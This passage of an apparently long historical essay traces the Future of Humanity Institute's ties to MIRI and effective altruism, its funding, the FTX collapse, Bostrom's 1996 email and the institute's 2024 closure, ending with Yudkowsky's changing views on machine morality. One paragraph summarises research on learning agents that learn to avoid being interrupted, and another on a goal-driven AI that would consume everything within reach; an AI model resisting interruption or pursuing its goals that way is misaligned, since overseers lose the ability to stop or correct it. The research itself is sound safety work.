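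FHI's own event, on the impacts and risks of such machines, followed on 10 and 11 December. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced that the institute had awarded its Turing Prize to Bill Hibbard for a paper on avoiding unintended AI behaviour. Yudkowsky had criticised Hibbard's proposal about smiling faces, and Hibbard had rejected the criticism, so the institute was evidently willing to reward work by someone who disagreed with its co-founder.

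The two institutes reportedly also held a planning meeting that month, and Bostrom was reportedly an adviser to the Singularity Institute. Neither fact would show much about where ideas originated, because groups that plan together may only want to avoid duplicating work, and advisers often lend a small organisation their name without directing its research.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) later did closer technical work together. MIRI led a week-long mathematics workshop at FHI in November 2013, and FHI hosted another workshop with MIRI in July 2014, the month *Superintelligence* came out. According to FHI's *Annual Review 2016*, ten members of MIRI flew to Oxford in May 2016 for a week on how to control AI. The institutes then ran a 22-day series of talks and workshops in Berkeley, which drew more than fifty people from 25 institutions.

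That year Jan Leike, an FHI research associate, worked with Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI to solve a long-standing version of a problem in game theory. Two players who learn from each other's moves should start with beliefs that give at least some probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategy the other is really using. This is hard to arrange when each player's strategy depends on what he believes about the other. MIRI was an important technical partner for FHI, but by then it was no longer the only one, as FHI's researchers were also meeting DeepMind's every week.

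### Posts and projects shared with effective altruists

Ord connected FHI to effective altruism before the movement had a name. Ough says he was among the first people Bostrom selected, but he is not one of the four researchers Rice's timeline lists as joining in 2006. The LessWrong Wiki lists him as a research associate, the title Hanson held, so he may have been an affiliate before he had a salaried post. Ord was already writing with Bostrom in 2006.

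Despite that early connection, Ord's charity, Giving What We Can, began with poverty in the developing world, not AI or extinction. Sandberg singles out an early paper in which Ord showed that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by several orders of magnitude. If one programme does 100 times as much good per pound as another, a donor who picks the worse one loses 99% of the good the money could have done. Ord knew Bostrom's work when he made this argument, so a shared affiliation does not show that two people were already pursuing the same cause.

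The Global Priorities Project started in January 2014 as a pilot inside the Centre for Effective Altruism. Ord and the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, both of FHI, were key members, and it later became a joint project of FHI and the Centre. In September 2014, Bostrom, Ord, MacAskill and four others published a policy brief on unprecedented technological risks. In October 2016, a British parliamentary committee drew on the project's written evidence when it recommended a standing commission on AI. Three months later, the government said it would set one up.

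In July 2014 Bostrom spoke about crucial considerations at Good Done Right, a conference on effective altruism in Oxford. Sandberg explains these as facts or arguments that radically change the expected value of a course of action, like realising that you have been holding the map upside down. For somebody comparing charities by the number of lives they save today, the possible size of the future could be such a consideration. Bostrom was presenting his way of thinking to people who were deciding where to give, though an invitation to speak shows interest rather than agreement.

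Two years later FHI hired MacAskill and Hilary Greaves to set up a proposed Oxford Institute for Effective Altruism, which would study the movement's ideas academically. Luke Ding, a donor, offered to pay MacAskill's full salary for five years, and to fund Greaves for four years from mid-2017 if nobody else would. In 2019 MacAskill and Greaves wrote "The Case for Strong Longtermism", which cites Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste". The staff record and the citation together are better evidence of influence than either would be alone.

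The shared building is weaker evidence. In its first years FHI had offices in Littlegate House with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, an Oxford research centre whose subject was close to FHI's work on human enhancement. In 2021 FHI moved to Trajan House, which also held the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar nonprofits. FHI was then about sixteen years old, and Ord had already published *The Precipice*. Sharing a building with these groups may have helped later projects, but it began too late to explain how effective altruists first took up existential risk.

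Sandberg says FHI and effective altruists influenced each other. On his account, effective altruists took up FHI's ideas about existential risk and macrostrategy, the study of how present actions might affect humanity's long-term future. He says FHI learned from effective altruists to choose research topics by counterfactual impact, meaning the difference its work would make compared with what would happen anyway.

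The first half agrees with the published citations. The second half needs qualifying, because FHI had a similar policy before the movement existed. In the institute's first progress report, from April 2006, Bostrom wrote that it would concentrate on questions open to analysis where new insights "would bring the greatest payoff" for humanity's ability to navigate its future. Sandberg himself says that one of the institute's earliest discussions was about how to set priorities, and that it looked for topics where its marginal benefit was greatest. Effective altruists may have made this reasoning more explicit, but they probably did not introduce it.

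Nick Beckstead was a research fellow at FHI from June 2013 to November 2014 and was there while Bostrom was finishing *Superintelligence*. He then moved to Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, where he investigated both of its large grants to FHI.

### FHI's income

FHI had many small sources of money and, in its later years, one very large one. Sandberg gives the figures up to 2016 and the main awards after that. Open Philanthropy (2017) explains its first large grant to FHI, and Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* covers the second.

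| Date | Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Martin School | £1.3m | Founding grant and extensions |
| 2012–2014 | Martin School | £1.2m | Programme on future technology |
| 2012–2014 | One private donor | £225,000 | Supplement to that programme |
| Before 2016 | Individual donors | £760,000 | Donations |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin | £0.9m | Systemic risk in insurance |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8m | AI safety and strategy |
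| 2015 | European Research Council | €2m | Decisions under radical uncertainty |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $115,652 | A biosecurity specialist |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.62m | Reserves and junior staff |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Up to £13.3m | AI, biosecurity, macrostrategy and training |
| Various | Open Philanthropy | About $6.1m in five grants | Research scholars, doctoral students, administration and a survey |

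Sandberg says that from 2005 to 2016, 60% of the funding came from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The sums he lists fit this. If the £225,000 is separate from the other donations, the sums total about £4.4 million, of which the Martin School gave 57%, Amlin 21% and private donors 22%.

Sandberg's percentages leave out some public and charitable money. The European Union paid for a project on human enhancement between 2006 and 2008, and the two 2015 awards were worth roughly £2.6 million at that year's exchange rates. Including the 2015 awards raises the total to about £7 million and lowers the Martin School's share to 36%. Sandberg may have omitted them because FHI would spend most of the money later. His percentages are therefore a fair guide to the years before *Superintelligence* but not to everything FHI had won by 2016.

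The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) announced a donation of *up to* £13.3 million, with £6 million committed at once and more earmarked for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy puts the maximum at £13,428,434 over three years and the amount committed at $12,250,810, which is £9.4 million at about $1.30 to the pound, or 70% of the maximum. Sandberg adds that a large part remained unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process appointments and later froze hiring. Measuring effective altruists' influence by the headline figure therefore overstates what FHI could do with the money.

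Open Philanthropy's eight recorded grants for FHI add up to about $20.4 million, which agrees with the figure of over $20 million in the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*. In its first decade, FHI had run on a few hundred thousand pounds a year.

### Did effective altruists' money produce *Superintelligence*?

Open Philanthropy is very unlikely to have funded Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which was published in July 2014, because its first recorded grant to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) came in September 2016. The first large sums after publication came from other funders. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, made its grants in July 2015, largely with money from Elon Musk, who had publicly praised the book. The European Research Council's award followed two months later.

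Some private donors before 2016 could have been rationalists or effective altruists. LessWrong readers discussed FHI's needs in 2011, 2012 and 2013, and Dewey appealed for donations there in September 2014. Even if all of those private donors had come from the two movements, they would have supplied only about a fifth of the income Sandberg counts.

But a fifth of the income could have paid for more than a fifth of the useful time. Sandberg quotes a LessWrong reply saying that FHI's research was so scattered because the institute didn't have enough money from private philanthropists and had to chase academic grants, which obliged it to work on less important problems. A modest unconditional gift might therefore have freed Bostrom to write when a larger academic grant would have kept him busy with something else. The accounts don't show that this happened, but the share of income doesn't rule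 it out.

The book's role in bringing in the later money is harder to establish. Sandberg says that funding rose substantially after the book's success, and the Open Philanthropy page on the 2017 grant gives direct evidence of a connection. Beckstead considered *Superintelligence* FHI's most significant output and the best strategic analysis to date of the risks from advanced AI. He said a key potential benefit of the grant was that it might increase Bostrom's output.

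Beckstead also liked that FHI's researchers had values aligned with effective altruism and that the institute was working with DeepMind. He had worked at FHI alongside Bostrom, so he was well informed, but his praise is weaker evidence of what an outsider would have thought. FHI staff reviewed the page before Open Philanthropy published it.

Good Ventures, the philanthropic organisation behind the 2018 donation along with Open Philanthropy, was founded only in 2011 and ran the Open Philanthropy Project until 2017. Effective altruists could hardly have given FHI millions in 2006, whatever they thought of its research. They might have funded it in the later 2010s even if Bostrom had written a different book, though perhaps with less money or on other terms.

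One of Beckstead's reservations was that much of FHI's most valuable work came from Bostrom, whose research already had funding and who gave junior staff relatively little guidance. Twice as much money might therefore produce much less than twice as much good work. Bostrom's existing funding suggests that the movement was not paying for his thinking. FHI was spending around £1 million a year and planned to put £1 million of the grant into reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million. The remaining £620,000 or so would support new junior staff.

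The large grants paid for FHI's growth. In its early years it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. By the end of 2016 it had about 24 people, including associates and support staff, and at its peak just before the pandemic it had around 40. The 2018 award helped pay for a two-year programme for young researchers, doctoral scholarships, and work on biosecurity and AI governance. Effective altruists' support could have been decisive for the ideas that came out of those programmes, but the largest recorded supporter of *Superintelligence* was the Martin School.

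### Offshoots and alumni

Some of FHI's largest projects outlived it, including its Governance of AI Program, which studied how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. The political scientist Allan Dafoe came in 2017 to establish the programme, which Open Philanthropy's general grant of that year helped fund. The programme became FHI's biggest team. In 2021 it left Oxford to escape the philosophy faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The programme is more clearly a product of effective altruists' money than anything Bostrom wrote before 2015, but its purpose follows from a worry FHI's members already had, that even a technical method for making AI safe would not be enough if nobody used it.

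Other organisations grew out of FHI less directly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, helped create the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and became its founding executive director. Katja Grace worked with Owain Evans of FHI and others to start the project that became AI Impacts, which collects experts' forecasts about AI. Ord now works with MacAskill at Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford that studies the transition to superintelligent machines.

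FHI's links with AI companies began before its staff went to work for them. In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind published "Safely Interruptible Agents". If people keep stopping a machine that learns by trial and error, it may learn to avoid the situations in which they stop it. They studied how to interrupt certain kinds of learning agent repeatedly without the agents learning from the interruptions. A year earlier Armstrong had worked on a related problem with Yudkowsky in "Corrigibility". The records show few other cases in which someone at FHI took a problem from work with Yudkowsky into a paper with an AI company.

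Ough writes that dozens of former FHI staff now work at leading AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. According to Asterisk, Leike went from FHI to DeepMind, later led alignment work at OpenAI and then joined Anthropic. The magazine discloses that Open Philanthropy also funds it. Evans helped create a widely used test of whether language models give true answers.

Such careers are hard to interpret because FHI attracted people who were already worried about AI. Former employees may have gone there because of their views rather than learned them there.

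Paul Christiano's career shows how hard it is to trace influence through institutional records. In late 2012 he spent a week working with Yudkowsky and two others on a problem in Friendly AI, and the Singularity Institute thought the result worth one to three papers. According to Ough, he also spent time at FHI, after which he and Leike helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. AI companies now use it in all the major language models. Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom's could both claim Christiano as an associate, but one would have to examine Christiano's papers, drafts and correspondence to find out whether either man influenced the method.

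## The FTX collapse, the 1996 email and the closure of the institute

Supporting FHI was easy for its allies while it was growing. It became harder after 2020, when Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped the institute from hiring, effective altruists lost one of their largest donors, and an old racist email of Bostrom's became public. His colleagues, his funders and the movements that had learned from him had to decide how far to support him and his institute.

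### FTX's money and its loss

Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, became a billionaire through his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. In February 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund to pay for longtermist projects. The fund aimed to spend up to $1 billion that year, according to Howcroft's *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023). It had given away more than $190 million by the time FTX failed, according to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022). That sum is about nine times the total of Open Philanthropy's recorded grants for FHI. The Centre for Effective Altruism received some of the money. Inside Philanthropy adds that people had expected the fund to supply as much as 40% of the movement's longtermist grants in 2022, and that some worried about one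 donor steering the field towards his own views.

FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* names a team of four. Three of them had links to Bostrom's institute, FHI, and helped decide where a very large sum should go. Nick Beckstead, the chief executive, had been a research fellow at FHI before he investigated its grants for Open Philanthropy, and EA Forum's *Nick Beckstead* says he joined Bankman-Fried's foundation in November 2021. William MacAskill had joined FHI's payroll in 2016. Leopold Aschenbrenner had been an intern there and, by Sandberg's account, worked with Philip Trammell on how economic growth affects existential risk.

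It is hard to find out how much of this money FHI received. Asterisk describes a summer in which every other person at Trajan House, including FHI staff, seemed to be travelling to or from the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning his giving. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined FHI in 2019, recalls the mood as "pretty buoyant". Toby Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved. But Ough mentions no FTX grant to FHI, and Sandberg doesn't mention FTX in his account of the institute's final years. The faculty had also frozen FHI's fundraising by then, so a grant would have been hard to accept. The collapse probably hurt FHI's staff more by ending their hopes of future projects and jobs than by reducing their income.

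FTX collapsed in November 2022, not in October as Ough writes. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, as Reynolds reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues questioned the "legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had been paying for their work. They expected many promised grants to go unpaid. Howcroft found researchers at leading universities who never received their money, including a Cambridge student who dropped out. Howcroft also found others who were trying to pay grants back before anyone could order them to. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year after the collapse.

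MacAskill tweeted that Bankman-Fried had deceived him, according to Fortune (2022). The research group Our World in Data had applied to the fund and received an offer, but its trustees turned the money down after checking where it came from.

Commenters on the team's resignation statement argued over whether leading effective altruists should have known better. One of them, Kerry Vaughan, wrote that friends had worked at Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, during its first six months, and that many of the staff then left together. They had objected to his risk-taking and to how loosely he kept track of other people's money. Vaughan also wrote that Bankman-Fried had registered the firm in his name alone, contrary to the founders' agreement, and that nobody saw a problem because "everyone trusted each other as EAs". Vaughan believed much of this was common knowledge among the movement's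 leaders, but did not accuse them of knowing about fraud.

One former employee replied that the summary was inaccurate and there was no elaborate conspiracy. Another thought Vaughan had overstated the final dispute but not gotten it fundamentally wrong. Both wrote from memory, and the second admitted he or she had clashed with Bankman-Fried more than anyone else at the firm had. If Vaughan is right about the ownership, the founders needed a contract but relied on their shared ideals instead.

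### The 1996 email

Two months later, an email that Bostrom had sent to the Extropians list in 1996, when he was 23, caused trouble for him. The email, preserved in the same archive as his arguments with Yudkowsky, was part of a discussion of offensive ways of communicating. According to Ough, Bostrom wrote that he had always liked an "uncompromisingly objective" way of speaking, and that a correct statement appealed to him more if it was repugnant. His example was a sentence calling Black people "more stupid" than white people. He said that he liked the sentence and thought it was true.

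He added that he did not dislike Black people or think it right to treat them badly. From what he had read, he thought their average IQ was probably lower than that of humanity in general. He wrote that most people would hear his sentence as a declaration of hatred, and he used a racial slur to spell out what he imagined they would hear.

Émile Torres, a former longtermist who had become a critic of the movement, found the email. Bostrom heard that it was about to come out and published it himself, with an apology dated 9 January 2023. He does not use Twitter, so Sandberg posted the document there the same day.

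In the apology, Bostrom called the email disgusting and said that it did not represent his views "then or now" and that he had apologised for it within 24 hours. He called it a moral travesty that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care leads to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive ability. He wrote that it was outside his expertise whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, and he left that question to others. He said he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the word, but favoured giving parents wide choice over genetic screening and some kinds of enhancement. He said he was publishing the email because he feared smear campaigns.

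The apology is clearest about the slur and less clear about the claim Bostrom had said he believed. "Then or now" implies that he never really held that belief, which is hard to reconcile with the email's plain statement that he did. He also declined to discuss genetics, leaving readers to guess at his present opinion. Much of the later argument was about this ambiguity in his views.

### How effective altruists responded

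The Centre for Effective Altruism responded on 12 January in a one-paragraph statement posted by its spokesman (Hashim (2023), *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email*). The Centre began with what it called a core belief of the movement, that all people count equally, and condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words". It did not mention his work or his part in the movement's history.

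Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected the next morning on the EA Forum. He complained that nobody could tell whether the Centre was condemning the email or the apology, and said that the statements in the apology seemed reasonable to him and to many other effective altruists. He also denied that equal worth was a core belief of effective altruism. Effective altruists often measure health benefits in quality-adjusted years of life, so saving a young person usually scores higher than saving an old one. He thought people were roughly equal in moral importance only because, as far as anyone can tell, their minds differ so little. He wrote that effective altruism would face a real dilemma if human populations did differ greatly in the relevant ways.

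Another commenter, Amber Dawn, answered that equality meant simply that one person's wellbeing is no more important than another's. Saving the young person scores higher because that person has more wellbeing to lose. Likewise, a donor can prefer giving to the poor without thinking that the rich matter less. On her reading, equality is a principle that no discovery about intelligence could overturn, whereas Habryka treated it as a conclusion that rests on facts. Someone who agrees with Habryka can leave a factual question about groups open, as Bostrom had, without thinking that this breaks any commitment of the movement. Dawn's view also allows the question to stay open, but someone who holds it will expect an apology to say plainly that the answer would not change anyone's worth.

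In one copy of the thread, the Centre's statement has a score of 5, Habryka's objection 177 and Dawn's reply 187. Readers evidently disliked the statement, but the scores don't show that they sided with Bostrom. On 20 January Hashim explained that the statement was a reaction to the email, that he had drafted it as a quotation for journalists, and that posting it on the forum in that form was a mistake. He apologised for the lack of precision but stood by the condemnation.

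Some of the comments were about loyalty. A user called Sabs accused the Centre of "publicly knifing a long-term colleague and movement founder figure" when it could have said nothing. Sabs thought one should expect this from people who try to maximise the good they do, because they will support a colleague only as long as he seems useful. Another user replied that trust does not mean keeping quiet about seriously bad behaviour, and that leaders should expect more scrutiny than other people.

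Critics of the email disagreed about the apology. *Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* says it read like damage control and suggests that Bostrom might still hold the old views to some degree. A Nigerian commenter in Britain, replying to Banu's *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* (2023), found the email distasteful but thought slightly better of Bostrom after the apology because he had not pretended to hold more acceptable opinions. EA Forum's *Bostrom apology* lists several posts on the affair, one of them with 211 comments. Such threads over-represent people who felt strongly enough to write, so they cannot show what most effective altruists thought, and Habryka's comment does not represent the rationalists as a whole.

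Torres and other critics took both documents as evidence that eugenics motivated longtermism. Some of Bostrom's colleagues at FHI also disapproved of the apology. One alumnus, quoted anonymously in Asterisk, called it "insensitive" and said the affair had further damaged the institute's reputation. Sandberg posted the apology as a personal favour to Bostrom, so we can't infer from this whether Sandberg liked the wording.

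### Oxford's investigation

The university suspended Bostrom while it and the philosophy faculty investigated. According to a copy of Wikipedia's *Nick Bostrom*, the chair of the faculty's board told students she was "appalled and upset" by the email. During the suspension Bostrom could not contact his colleagues or do any FHI work. Ough reports that the staff asked the university what would happen to the institute, but the university would not discuss this with them because such questions were for the director.

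The investigation ended on 10 August 2023, seven months after Bostrom's apology. The university told him "we do not consider you to be a racist" and said it considered his apology sincere. He went back to work and added an extract from the decision to the page with his apology. Bostrom chose and shortened the extract, so it may leave out criticism. It deals with his views and sincerity but does not cover whether the apology was well judged or whether the email had harmed FHI.

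### From the hiring freeze to the closure

FHI was in trouble with the faculty long before the email came out. Sandberg says the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed the freeze was meant to throttle FHI's work. In 2019, when the staff listed dangers to the institute itself in a shared document, many had suggested some kind of administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze.

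FHI's members describe a fast-moving institute inside a slow organisation. Carrick Flynn, one of its administrators, wrote or read 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. The staff named a unit of work, "the Oxford", after this. In 2020 Jan Kulveit wanted to expand a Covid-19 forecasting project to warn the whole world about second waves. A donor offered the money, but the expansion never happened because the project needed outside software engineers and accepting the grant would have been too difficult for the university.

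The faculty's complaints are harder to document, because Chris Timpson, who became its chair in 2018, declined to comment and the university gave Ough only its public statement. Most of what we know comes from FHI's own people. Staff used Gmail when they should have used the university's system and travelled without risk assessments. Once they bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. These lapses sound too small to justify closing a research institute, but they created work for a small administration, because FHI had grown larger than the faculty responsible for it and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers.

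Effective altruists tried to help the institute, but at least one attempt probably made things worse. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to urge the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was poorly received. Bypassing the faculty may have confirmed its impression that FHI thought itself above the rules.

In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built up FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with the staff and some of the institute's allies. Ough, who has read the letter, describes it as gentle in tone and serious in substance. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership, but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with his staff and put his own research ahead of the institute's relations with Oxford. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had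 not sent it there. Bostrom called it well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm". He blamed effective altruists' culture of extreme openness, and thought the letter had set back FHI's dealings with the university by about a year. Cotton-Barratt said in 2024 that he had hoped it would help FHI improve.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was blunter in his comments on Sandberg's report on 19 and 20 April 2024. He wrote that the breakdown had not been one-sided, and predicted that Bostrom's "garden variety incompetence" in managing the faculty was the largest single cause of the closure. He had dealt with the faculty for four years and believed he had partly repaired relations for a time. Ough quotes another of his comments, that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He knew the early years at first hand but left long before the freeze, so his view of how it ended is inferred from that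 earlier period. Flynn wrote in the same thread that "FHI died because Oxford killed it".

These accounts are compatible. Poor relations could have made the faculty unwilling to make an effort for FHI, and the faculty's restrictions could then have damaged the institute. Sandberg, who accuses the faculty of gradually suffocating FHI, concedes that the institute did not put enough effort into university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, thinks Bostrom was an autocratic leader who overrode signs that things were going wrong. She also thinks a good part of FHI's research was of low quality.

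By June 2022 the institute had shrunk to the size it had been five years earlier. Senior staff considered appointing a chief executive to run it under Bostrom's intellectual direction, moving to an Oxford college or the physics faculty, or leaving the university. None of these plans succeeded. In late 2023 the philosophy faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. In March 2024 Hammond learned that the institute was closing when a university IT worker asked for his computer back. FHI closed on 16 April.

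### Did the email or the movement's reputation matter?

Oxford gave no specific reason in its public statement, which said that the university regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Bostrom told Ough that officials had said the university lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute and, when he asked, had denied that the email had anything to do with the closure. Oxford has not contradicted him, but the denial is known only through Bostrom, who had good reason to welcome it.

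Neither the FTX collapse nor the 1996 email can have started FHI's decline, because the freeze began about two years before FTX collapsed and more than two years before the email became public. The loss of FTX's money is also a poor explanation for the institute's closure, because a large part of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was still unspent.

The email may still have mattered indirectly. For seven months in 2023, when the institute needed someone to negotiate for it, its director could not speak to his staff, and the university would not talk to them without him. A few months after he returned, the faculty decided against renewing the contracts. Even if no official ever counted the email against FHI, the institute lost time it badly needed during the suspension. Nobody can say whether the rescue plans would otherwise have worked. At FHI's wake, in an Oxford pub, Ord called its closure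 "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

The evidence that Oxford closed FHI because of its links with effective altruism is thin. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Ough that the university had a "weird beef" with the movement, apparently out of personal grudges, but Ough reports no example. The Global Priorities Institute, where MacAskill worked, belonged to the same faculty and was still open when FHI closed. Its more conventional research may be why the faculty tolerated it, but its survival at that point shows that a close link with effective altruism was not enough to get an institute shut. The faculty did not object to FHI's subject either, since within four months Oxford announced a new laboratory there for "big-picture thinking" about AI, with entirely different staff.

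### Where they went, and what loyalty was worth

Bostrom moved to the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit whose website did not yet exist when FHI closed. A commenter on Sandberg's report found that the nonprofit had registered as a company in August 2023, the month the investigation ended. He or his associates had therefore prepared an alternative before the faculty announced its decision on the contracts. Bostrom told Ough that he was "now a free man" and had had enough of academia. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm, and Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that works on safe AI. Eric Drexler kept working on AI strategy. Ord worked on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School and, by 2025, at Forethought with MacAskill. Most of them were still working on the problems they had studied at FHI.

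Effective altruists' organisations treated Bostrom separately from his ideas, and did not act as if sharing his views about the future obliged them to protect him. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned him within three days of the date on his apology, without anyone there having to give up existential risk or longtermism. Open Philanthropy had funded FHI and lobbied for it at Oxford, which showed some loyalty, but a funder also has an interest in its grants being spent. Habryka defended parts of the apology because he thought them reasonable, and would presumably have done the same for a stranger.

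FHI's own staff were more attached to an institution, Oxford, and valued its name enough to be reluctant to leave even after the freeze. The AI governance team that FHI had created left in 2021 and continued after the institute closed.

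## Participants' recollections and community surveys

When the surviving debate on the Extropians list ended in March 1999, Yudkowsky still trusted beings more intelligent than humans to make their own moral judgements. By the end of 2002 he thought that acting on this trust would have wiped out humanity. He explained the change in September 2008 in a series of autobiographical posts for Overcoming Bias. The posts, which LessWrong now hosts, give his younger selves names such as "Eliezer1997" and refer to them in the third person.

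### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls reading Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* at age nine. Pournelle was responding to writers who expected famine and exhausted resources, and Yudkowsky came away picturing scientists and engineers opposed by fearful regulators. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls his parents telling him that experience mattered more than intelligence, for instance when he questioned their Jewish religion. He decided that people who played down intelligence did not understand it. When he encountered the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996, he knew at once that he would spend his life bringing it about.

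Yudkowsky recalls that someone asked him how he knew a superintelligence would be moral, since intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. He thought this was denial. He had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, he reasoned, and nobody could explain the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee. He concluded that superintelligence would bring "supermorality" with it. He does not name the questioner, but it was probably not Bostrom in December 1998, because Yudkowsky places the question at the start of his mistake, which he says he was already defending with formal arguments in 1997.

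Yudkowsky posted an argument to the Extropians that sets aside the possibility that nothing has value. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he recalls using it against anyone who warned that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He argued that such a person had to believe either that wiping out humanity was right, or that nothing was right, in which case there was no reason not to build the machine. The argument overlooks the possibility of a machine that understands what people mean by "right" but has no wish to do it. By 2008 he thought he had missed this because he had imagined "should" as a force that would move any mind able to grasp it.

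Yudkowsky found another flaw in the arithmetic. If every outcome has the same value, the case drops out of the calculation, whether that value is zero or 100. He had been treating value as a substance that the universe might or might not contain, when the calculation depends only on whether some outcomes are better than others. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, he describes a further gap, which is that the superintelligence would need a method for discovering morality. If an earlier machine supplied the method, that machine would have needed one too, so a person would have had to write the first.

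Yudkowsky began to worry about human extinction before he had any doubts about machine morality. In 1997 or 1998 he joined a debate about whether people could defend themselves against molecular nanotechnology. Some of his fellow enthusiasts trusted unbreakable walls of diamond-like material to protect them. He pointed out that diamond doesn't withstand a nuclear weapon, and that attackers had held the advantage since 1945. By the end of the debate he had realized that humanity might not survive. He still planned to build AI quickly, but his reason was now to get it before nanotechnology. The archive supports his memory of this reason, since he gave Paul Hughes much the same one in December 1998.

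Yudkowsky's first doubt about morality came in 2000. As he tells it in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. By his own argument this preference did not matter, because nothing would be right or wrong in a meaningless world. But people who had it would have a reason to oppose his project. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the newly founded Singularity Institute and would presumably rather stay alive. Yudkowsky felt that someone who helps you out of altruism should not come to regret it, so he set out to design a fallback morality for the AI in case it found none of its own.

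Yudkowsky thought he was fixing a small flaw, but to do it he had to ask, for the first time, how a programmer would actually write values into a machine. He says that this practice slowly changed his mind, whatever his reasons for starting it. In 2001 he could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, but he still planned to start programming as soon as he had the money.

Yudkowsky traces the final break to a science-fiction story he never finished. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he explains that the plot involved a physical effect that made a particular outcome happen without any thought. If C had to happen, so did B, which led to C, and A, which led to B. He had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, two very different processes that produce complicated designs. With this third example, he saw that all three squeeze the future into a narrow part of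 what is possible. He called anything that does this an optimisation process.

Yudkowsky now pictured an artificial mind much as Bostrom had described RatioBot to him in March 1999, as a planner that would steer towards whatever outcomes its utility function happened to score highest. This view is close to the orthogonality thesis. Looking back at his 1997 design, Yudkowsky decided that it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

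In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky dates this realisation to late 2002. He decided that he had to stop and say he did not know how to build a safe AI, and he lost standing among people who respected only those ready to write code. He thought it had taken him six years because, although he knew that he himself could die and wore his seat belt, he had never really believed that the future could be lost.

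### How reliable is his account?

Yudkowsky warns readers that his memory may be unreliable. He was unsure of the order of events and even of the years, people who were there had already corrected him once, and he could not bear to reread his old writing. One commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* thought most of the change had happened about a year earlier, and remembered intense relief when a text he calls CAFAI, apparently *Creating Friendly AI*, came out in late 2000 or early 2001. The finished version is dated June 2001, so this memory may be slightly off too, unless the commenter had read a draft.

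The documents suggest that both men's recollections have a basis in fact. In the abstract of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky asks whether a new mind's actions would be benevolent or malevolent, a question he had no need to ask when he was younger and believed in supermorality. So he had already given up most of that belief by June 2001. The change he dates to late 2002 seems to be his loss of confidence in his own plan. He later told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, but was unsure what to say about his writing from 2002 and 2003.

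Yudkowsky does not mention Bostrom in any of these posts, though he names other people who affected him, including Pournelle, Atkins and Emil Gilliam. Gilliam told him in 2002 that his picture of AI was too much like his picture of a human mind. If Yudkowsky had remembered Bostrom's arguments as a turning point, he would have had no obvious reason to leave them out. But he was writing from memory and using his own life to teach lessons about reasoning, and mentioning that a friend had pointed out an error years before would not much help a lesson about noticing one's own errors.

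The doubt Yudkowsky recalls from 2000 also resembles a remark Bostrom made to him in December 1998, that he would favour human survival even if it were slightly immoral. Yudkowsky may have remembered the objection and forgotten who made it. But the idea could also have come from Hughes, who had put his own survival ahead of the singularity in the same thread, and it is simple enough that Yudkowsky could have thought of it himself. The two-year gap makes a direct effect less likely but does not rule it out.

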